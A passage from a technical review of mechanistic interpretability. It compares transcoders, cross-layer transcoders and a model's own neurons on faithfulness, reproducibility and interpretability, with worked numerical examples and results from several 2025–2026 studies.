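The two versions give the same output at p but respond differently to small changes in the input. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only the first output coordinate, while the datapoint feature raises all three. In these coordinates, the Jacobian at p is the identity matrix for the original layer and a matrix of ones for the transcoder.

Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

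‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. In the example it is 6, because six off-diagonal entries are 1 instead of 0.

Computing full Jacobians for every token would take a great deal of computation. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and penalises the squared length of the difference between the results. If the entries of v are randomly +1 or −1, the average of this quantity equals the full penalty. In the example, the two vectors whose entries all have the same sign give 12 and the other six give 4, for an average of 6.

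Matching the Jacobian is reasonable because it is unaffected by some arbitrary choices in how the weights are written. Reordering a ReLU layer's neurons doesn't change its Jacobian, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Across many inputs, the Jacobian also records which neurons are active together.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the three coordinates involved remained slightly rotated.

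A transcoder can also exploit an L1 penalty by learning features that adjust the Jacobian but add almost nothing to the penalty. A feature with very large input weights and a very negative bias can respond steeply to small changes in the input even when its activation is only 0.01. A penalty closer to a count of active features, such as the tanh penalty used for cross-layer transcoders, discourages this.

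A perfect match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's may not be desirable. Suppose the original layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When that concept is present, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large singular value for it and nine small ones for the other things those neurons do. A transcoder that copied all ten would reproduce side effects of superposition. If it had only K active features, with K less than ten, it couldn't copy them all, because its Jacobian would have rank at most K. It is hard to know which part of the mismatch is harmless. In Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians, which the next section examines.

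### Worst-case error over a region

Another way to detect a datapoint feature is to look for the largest error anywhere near an input. The hand-built transcoder has no error at p, but at (1, 1.1, 1.1) it returns 1.2 in the first coordinate instead of 1. If each input coordinate can move by up to 0.1 from p, the largest error in any output coordinate is 0.2.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) formalize this idea in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set of inputs if, for every input in the set, each coordinate of its output is within δ of the layer's. They call the transcoder faithful if δ is small enough.

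Infinitely many inputs can't be checked one at a time, so a program called a verifier calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the error. It encloses each nonlinear function between two parallel lines and follows the enclosures through both networks. For example, suppose the original is ReLU(x) and the stand-in is ReLU(x − 0.1), with x between −1 and 1. The true maximum difference is 0.1, but the verifier's bound is 0.595. This bound is valid but loose because the enclosures have to cover the bend in each ReLU. If x is between 0.5 and 1, neither function bends and the bound is exactly 0.1.

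Ladner and Althoff prove that their algorithm's bound holds for every input in a box, a set in which each coordinate varies independently within a fixed range. They use the transcoder's single nonlinear step to keep the calculation manageable, with a running time proportional to O²H, where O is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of features.

The guarantee covers one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff choose the inputs by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, running the model and building a region around the resulting activations at each layer. They don't prove that every rewording of the sentence produces activations inside that region. Extending the guarantee to the whole model would require each block's possible outputs to fit inside the next block's region. For an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2, the regions were still about five times too small.

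In GPT-2, the worst-case error grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs. The errors that Ladner and Althoff found by searching for bad inputs grew too, so loose bounds don't explain the growth. When they retrained a GPT-2 SAE with the verifier's bound in the loss, that bound fell by about 90% and the SAE used fewer features. They don't report an equally large improvement for a transcoder in their main results.

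They also tested whether a feature-based reading of a sentence stays the same when the sentence is reworded. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared a transcoder's 20 strongest features before and after rewording. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either set) was 0.57, or roughly 14 of 20 features shared, after they replaced one word with a synonym. It was 0.31, or roughly 9 of 20, after a language model rewrote the sentence.

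Such changes don't prove that the transcoder is unfaithful, since the original model may also process the two sentences differently. In the GPT-2 experiments, replacing one word with a synonym changed the original model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. δ-equivalence avoids this problem by comparing the transcoder with the layer on the same input. But it is still a condition on outputs, and two networks with several layers can produce the same output for every input through different intermediate steps.

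### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are especially prone to this problem because a feature can write directly to later layers. On the capital-city prompt described earlier, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT's graph did not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful in this case.

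Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated the problem in a model they built by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

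For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e and h are 1 and f and g are 0, so i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and i is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on the outputs of both layers for all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four first-layer features each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Four more handled the cases where a pair was equal. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Removing the second-layer neuron from the original model destroys the answer, but the CLT's circuit doesn't show that this layer does anything. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same model did learn the second step.

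The usual sparsity penalties encourage such shortcuts. A TopK CLT has no penalty for extra output directions once a feature is active. In other CLTs, the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. The tanh in the penalty further reduces the amount added by extra directions.

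The incentive to replace a calculation with a lookup table weakens as the number of cases grows. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the lookup table would need 1,024 features for the yes cases alone, while the two-step calculation would need 21 neurons. Shortcuts are therefore most likely where there are few common cases, as with memorised text.

### Do real cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts?

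Lange and colleagues also looked for signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In per-layer transcoders trained jointly in the same way, active features were spread roughly evenly across layers. In a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer transcoders it built up steadily with depth.

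Both results fit the shortcut explanation, but they would also occur if the CLT were correctly merging repeated copies of the same feature, as intended. The concentration also doesn't occur in every CLT. When Zhuo and colleagues let a CLT for Qwen3-8B put its active features in any layer, most of the middle layers received more of them than the average layer.

A case study gives more specific evidence. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in lists of them. The second group was also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts, so it wasn't specific to the licence. Suppressing it made the model predict "selling"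 instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

The CLT had no counterpart to these verb features. Its graph led almost directly from the first two layers to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation. The per-layer graph suggests instead that the model uses its general grammar and adds a small correction for the memorised text. The steering results favour the per-layer account because they show that the verb features can affect the model's output. But these results don't establish how the model normally computes the answer, and Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

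*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* provides some preliminary evidence that a replacement can match a model's output closely without doing the same computation inside. In two open cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron of the original model.

However, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in their CLT graphs predicted the effect of removing the first feature from the original model fairly well (rank correlation 0.72). A CLT can therefore give useful predictions even when it leaves out steps.

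Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each output direction separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4 instead of 2. They had not tested this. A commenter on their LessWrong post tried it on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, but the CLT could still skip steps within that range.

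Another commenter questioned whether unfaithfulness matters if it never leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the toy CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that two models could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Testing their outputs would not show which method each model uses, so it would not be enough for someone who wants to know how they multiply. Testing outputs on a wide enough range of inputs might be enough for someone who only wants to predict behaviour.

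### A language model with known sparse parts

Hand-built models have known mechanisms but don't process language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models that do, on short children's stories. Each has five layers, and its MLP layers keep only the K largest activations:

y = Dᵀ TopK(ReLU(Eᵀx))

The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, eight of which are active on each token. Its neurons had an average automated explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. Because the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known directions, researchers can check whether a sparse method finds them.

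Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the output of the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and K = 8. The transcoder had a normalised error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. For each true output direction, they found the most similar direction in the dictionary and averaged the cosine similarities. The table gives averages over three training runs, including some with other settings.

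| Setting | Transcoder error | SAE error | Transcoder similarity | SAE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The SAE does worse despite having the easier task. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because many sets of directions can reconstruct the outputs, while a transcoder's features also have to be active on the right inputs. At K = 8, the transcoder also benefits from having the same form as the layer, but it still did better than the SAE in settings where the forms differ.

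The absolute similarities are less encouraging. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.709 are 45 degrees apart. For the true input directions, the transcoder's average similarity was only 0.564, or about 56 degrees. A set of 8,192 random directions would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder has learned a good deal about the layer's neurons. But it is far from having recovered them, even though it explains 99% of the variance in the layer's output and could in principle copy the layer exactly.

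The two measures weight neurons differently, which may account for part of the gap. A neuron that is rarely active has little effect on the error but counts as much as any other in the average similarity. The transcoder may therefore have recovered frequently active neurons well and rarely active ones badly, which would matter to anyone using it to look for rare behaviour.

### Is sparsity or imitation to blame for lost accuracy?

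Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K, including some without a sparsity constraint. They fitted the final loss L with

L = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream, which is 256. The fit explains 94.4% of the variation in loss among the models.

According to this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by only about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide would cancel the increase. The small exponent is partly a matter of scale, since width also has a modest effect. Going from M = 1 to M = 64 lowers the loss by about 15%. The 3% increase is also larger than those from replacing single layers in an earlier section, although those models had already been trained and only one layer was changed in each.

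A model that can adapt to sparsity from the start seems to lose fairly little accuracy by having few active neurons. A sparse replacement also works well when the layer it imitates is sparse, as the transcoder's 1% error shows. By contrast, the CLTs for ordinary language models described earlier left between 11% and 32% of the variance unexplained. In Pythia-160M, whose layers are dense, the plain transcoder also did slightly worse than the SAE, whereas here it did better. Together, these findings suggest that much of the accuracy loss comes from forcing a dense layer's computation into a sparse form it was never trained to have.

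Copying a sparse layer with a dense one also introduces error. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer with 8,192, and it had a normalised error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they" and for expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, but the dense layer was also eight times narrower, so its error can't be attributed to the change from sparse to dense alone.

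The comparison with ordinary models has a similar weakness, because children's stories contain fewer concepts than web text and the models differ greatly in size. Korznikov and colleagues' collection includes dense models trained on the same stories, so a fairer test would be to train the same transcoder on one of those and measure how far its error rises above 1%.

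## Are the original neurons already sparse enough?

The methods described so far mostly replace or rewrite a layer's own neurons, because researchers assumed that these neurons were too densely active and too polysemantic to study directly. If a few strong neurons produce most of the layer's output on each token, researchers could study those neurons instead. They would not need to train a dictionary, and they would be working with the model's own weights. The remaining doubt about mechanistic faithfulness would be what the weaker neurons contribute.

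Ye, Suzuki and colleagues tested this idea in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) by treating a layer's neurons as SAE features and counting only activations above a threshold. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, these neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

### Small circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a specific task. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "The parents" and gives each possible next token a logit, a raw score that it turns into a probability. The score m is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Harder sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb.

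They ranked the neurons by their influence on m in 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top k as the circuit. On 40 other pairs, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means every neuron is set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the model with nothing scores 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and keeping everything else. The score should then fall to about zero, which would rule out a second group of neurons that could do the same job.

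In earlier comparisons of this kind, neurons looked much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to two choices. The first was what to count as a neuron. Researchers had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the layer's output y, not with its hidden units z. A hidden unit's output direction usually has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of Llama's residual stream, so a circuit of one hidden unit could require thousands of output coordinates. Using the hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

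The other choice is how to rank the neurons. Most researchers used Integrated Gradients, which compares each sentence with a version whose subject has the opposite number, such as "The parent". If a neuron's activation is v in the original sentence and v′ in the altered one, its score is

(v − v′) × (average slope of m as the activation moves from v′ to v)

Estimating the average took ten backward passes, and the estimate can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one pass. RelP computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model that treats the attention patterns, the divisors in the normalising steps and the curved part of the Swish function as constants. This copy resembles the local replacement model from circuit tracing, but uses the layer's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features.

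The simplified copy still multiplies two numbers in each gated neuron, and RelP halves the slopes there. Suppose the numbers are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. The slope for each number is the other number, so multiplying each number by its slope gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. With the slopes halved, each result is 3, and the total is 6, which matches the product.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the gap with SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so the circuit uses fewer than one in 2,000. The result also held when the researchers compared each activation with zero instead of using the altered sentences.

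However, the task only involves choosing between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. The neurons outside the circuit also stayed at their average values, so they still supplied whatever these sentences have in common. The 200 neurons explain why the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but not how it predicts that a verb comes next.

In a less restricted example, Arora and colleagues studied questions that require the model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for the separate steps, such as finding the state, and showed that changing these neurons' activations could change the model's answer. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported similar steps using a cross-layer transcoder.

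### Two units per neuron

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski asked what transcoders offer that neurons don't. They first split each gated neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, because these add opposite vectors to the residual stream.

Each unit also has roughly its own input direction. A gated neuron's activation is f(gᵢ·x)(eᵢ·x), and when it is strong, gᵢ·x is usually positive and large enough that f barely changes it. The activation is then approximately

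(gᵢ·x)(eᵢ·x) = ¼[((eᵢ + gᵢ)·x)² − ((eᵢ − gᵢ)·x)²]

If both dot products are 3, the activation is ¼(36 − 0) = 9. If gᵢ·x is 3 and eᵢ·x is −3, it is ¼(0 − 36) = −9. The positive unit therefore responds to inputs along eᵢ + gᵢ, and the negative unit to inputs along gᵢ − eᵢ. This is only an approximation, and some neurons don't fit it, such as the "again" neuron from the first section, which showed its clearest pattern when both dot products were negative.

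For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the K strongest units in each layer, with K between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and 20,480 units, two for each neuron. The result works much like a narrow TopK transcoder whose weights come directly from the model.

### Better predictions, worse reconstruction

Pruning a layer in this way does a lot of damage at first. In Gemma 3 4B, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, which is worse than always returning the layer's mean output. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore trained a linear correction for each layer:

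ŷ = W y_K + b

Here y_K is the summed output of the K strongest neurons, and W is a square matrix initialized to the identity. With this correction, the model's predictions had a lower KL divergence from the original model's than with transcoders, and this held across several Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The FVU was still higher than with transcoders. Adding a linear bypass, as in a skip transcoder, closed at least part of that gap but did not improve the KL divergence.

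The correction doesn't remove the rank limit. W is the same for every token, so each neuron still writes one fixed direction, Wdᵢ instead of dᵢ, and the output combines only K directions. The model predicts well despite this limit, which suggests that much of the variance in a layer's output has little effect on next-token predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

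The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the correction was trained on KL as well as squared error. Transcoders are usually trained on squared error alone, although end-to-end training can improve their KL too. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same correction and training.

In attribution graphs on 30 prompts, with K between 10 and 100, the strongest neurons also had lower replacement scores than the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which use JumpReLU, but not lower than TopK transcoders.

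### Neurons inside transcoders

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built one graph from neurons and another from transcoder features for the same model, many units in the two graphs had nearly the same role. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of a single neuron with cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches don't occur by chance, since the best match among 20,480 random directions in a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions would usually have a similarity below 0.1.

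They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders. For some of them, the table gives the share of active features that were neuron features, using a threshold of 0.7. For the 1B and 4B Gemma models, it uses the transcoder with the lower K.

| Model | First half of the layers | Second half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
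| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski summarise their result as over half of the activations in late layers. By the measure in the table, the share exceeds half in 7 of the 13 transcoders and ranges from 14% to 59%. It is higher with the looser threshold of 0.6 and at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, where it reaches 83% in Gemma 3 27B.

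Neuron features make up only 7.2% of the dictionary in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B. They account for a much larger share of activations because they are active, on average, more than ten times as often as other features.

In layer 22 of the same model, a TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features had at least one match for 78% of the neurons. The figure was 93% with about 256,000 features and no higher with a million. Part of the training of a transcoder that starts from random weights therefore goes into relearning neurons that the model already has. The copies aren't exact, though, because a feature that matches a neuron is typically active only about a third as often as that neuron is among the 32 strongest. The feature may therefore pick out a more specific set of contexts.

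Some features that other researchers had studied also turned out to be neuron features. Anthropic had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line of text the model is. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features of this kind each followed the activity of a single neuron, and most of the seven also had weights that matched their neuron's.

Other work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three public transcoders. Removing their contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Weaker features that also wrote to the part of the residual stream used for addition had no strong effect.

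### Do the other features describe the original layer?

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so one can measure which features make it similar to the original layer's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other features together. In the late layers of the larger Gemma 3 models, the strongest neurons, without any correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that only the neuron features reflect how the layer computes.

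This test suits neurons better than other units because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over its neurons. Olah's argument in the previous section implies that a good transcoder would leave out part of that sum, the side effects of superposition. A low similarity could therefore mean either that the feature is an artifact of training or that it separates concepts that the neurons mix.

Comparing training runs avoids this problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. These are the results for TopK transcoders with K = 64:

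| Features in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

In the smallest dictionary, 78% of the features found in both runs were neuron features. Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide added only about 12,000 reproducible features. Most of the other features depended on the random starting point, so it is hard to argue that the model itself contains them.

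JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 appeared in both runs, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four-fifths of the reproducible features did not match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these features are. Most of the public transcoders in their study use JumpReLU, so the claim that only neuron features are stable seems too strong.

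The TopK features may agree poorly partly because training hardly moved them. Features that did not match neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while those that did match had turned almost completely away from theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

The starting point also affects how many features resemble neurons. When each encoder direction started near a neuron's, 92% of the features ended up with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Training also reached the same loss sooner when it started near the neurons. Many different dictionaries can approximate the layer about equally well, so a low error gives little reason to trust any one of them.

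### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Sparse probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a concept. Averaged over 113 tasks, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature in all nine comparisons. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, neurons had an AUC of 0.877 and transcoder features 0.849. AUC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

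The transcoders were consistently better than the neurons at detecting pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", using texts that contained only one of the two words as negative examples. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, while the best transcoder feature had 0.96 to 0.99. Eight neurons together reached at least 0.98. The information is therefore present in the neurons but spread over several of them, as Gurnee and colleagues had found in earlier models.

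A high AUC doesn't show that a unit represents the pair, so the researchers looked at the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma transcoder and 0.0% for neurons.

The advantage depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder matched the pair in 21.7% of cases, an ordinary TopK transcoder in 2.6% and the neurons in 0.6%. The advantage also depends on how many neurons the model has. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 90,000 expert neurons in each layer, and they matched the pair in 20.1% of cases. This fits the idea that superposition results from a shortage of neurons, although the evidence comes from a single model.

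Neurons also become harder to interpret when they are less active. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with the sort evaluation, in which a judge has to tell two units apart. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features when the test used each unit's strongest examples, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range of activations. Keeping only the K strongest neurons on a token doesn't remove this problem, because a neuron can be among the top K while its activation is far below its own maximum.

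In one case study, three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", but none is specific to red. The transcoder's features combine two to four neurons each, and some respond only to red. On texts where such a feature was active, the activations of its neuron formed a separate cluster. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can resolve some real polysemanticity.

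The case for neurons is also weaker in early layers. Neuron features made up at most a third of the transcoder features in the early part of the attribution graphs, compared with at least 40% in the late part for all but one transcoder. Single neurons also failed to represent word pairs in early layers. The researchers accept that transcoders may be better for studying early layers or very specific concepts. Their main results cover dense models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text, and all their interpretability scores are automated.

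### How many neurons have one meaning?

These experiments compare neurons with transcoders, but don't measure what share of a model's neurons a person could understand. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), splits each neuron into a positive and a negative pole, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

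Cammarata accepts that a neuron can respond to very different texts, but attributes most of this to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step makes sense. If superposition were the cause, concepts would share a neuron because they rarely interfere, and knowing one of them would be almost no help in predicting the others.

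If the concepts a neuron responds to are related, researchers can hope to explain the combination by studying the neuron's history or its circuits. But a person who sees only that the neuron is active still can't tell whether the text contains "diy" or "do it yourself".

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation one considers. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and warns against treating the number as precise.

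The figure also doesn't show how much the field has progressed. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures don't measure the same thing. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is a closer comparison. According to Hindustan Times, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from how "one main meaning" is defined.

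IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found that definition too loose and thought several of the examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture, since the neuron could have a different role in combination with others.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9%. That is a small increase for a change to the whole model, but many more units stay active than in a transcoder. In a layer with 10,240 neurons, like those of Gemma 3 4B, the remaining 7.8% would be about 800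 neurons per token, compared with a few dozen transcoder features.

Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they took part in, instead of by the topic of the text. Most neurons had either one group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron and tested it in several ways:

- A judge that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
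- When the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they recovered 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
- From the description, a model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the easiest of these results to achieve, because random text rarely contains anything similar to the neuron's concept. The simulation test is stronger because it measures whether a description can substitute for the neuron, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

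### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Most of the evidence for polysemantic neurons comes from the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neuron outputs to other layers.

A neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs and still have one simple effect on the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These contexts seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't include the name.

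Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still serve one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. The finding also doesn't make the neuron's inputs any easier to describe, and predicting when the neuron will be active still requires that description.

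They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, so the circuit for a single fact may be readable even if it is large.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, then tested whether they were useful in practice. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the model's behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and required no dictionary or labels.
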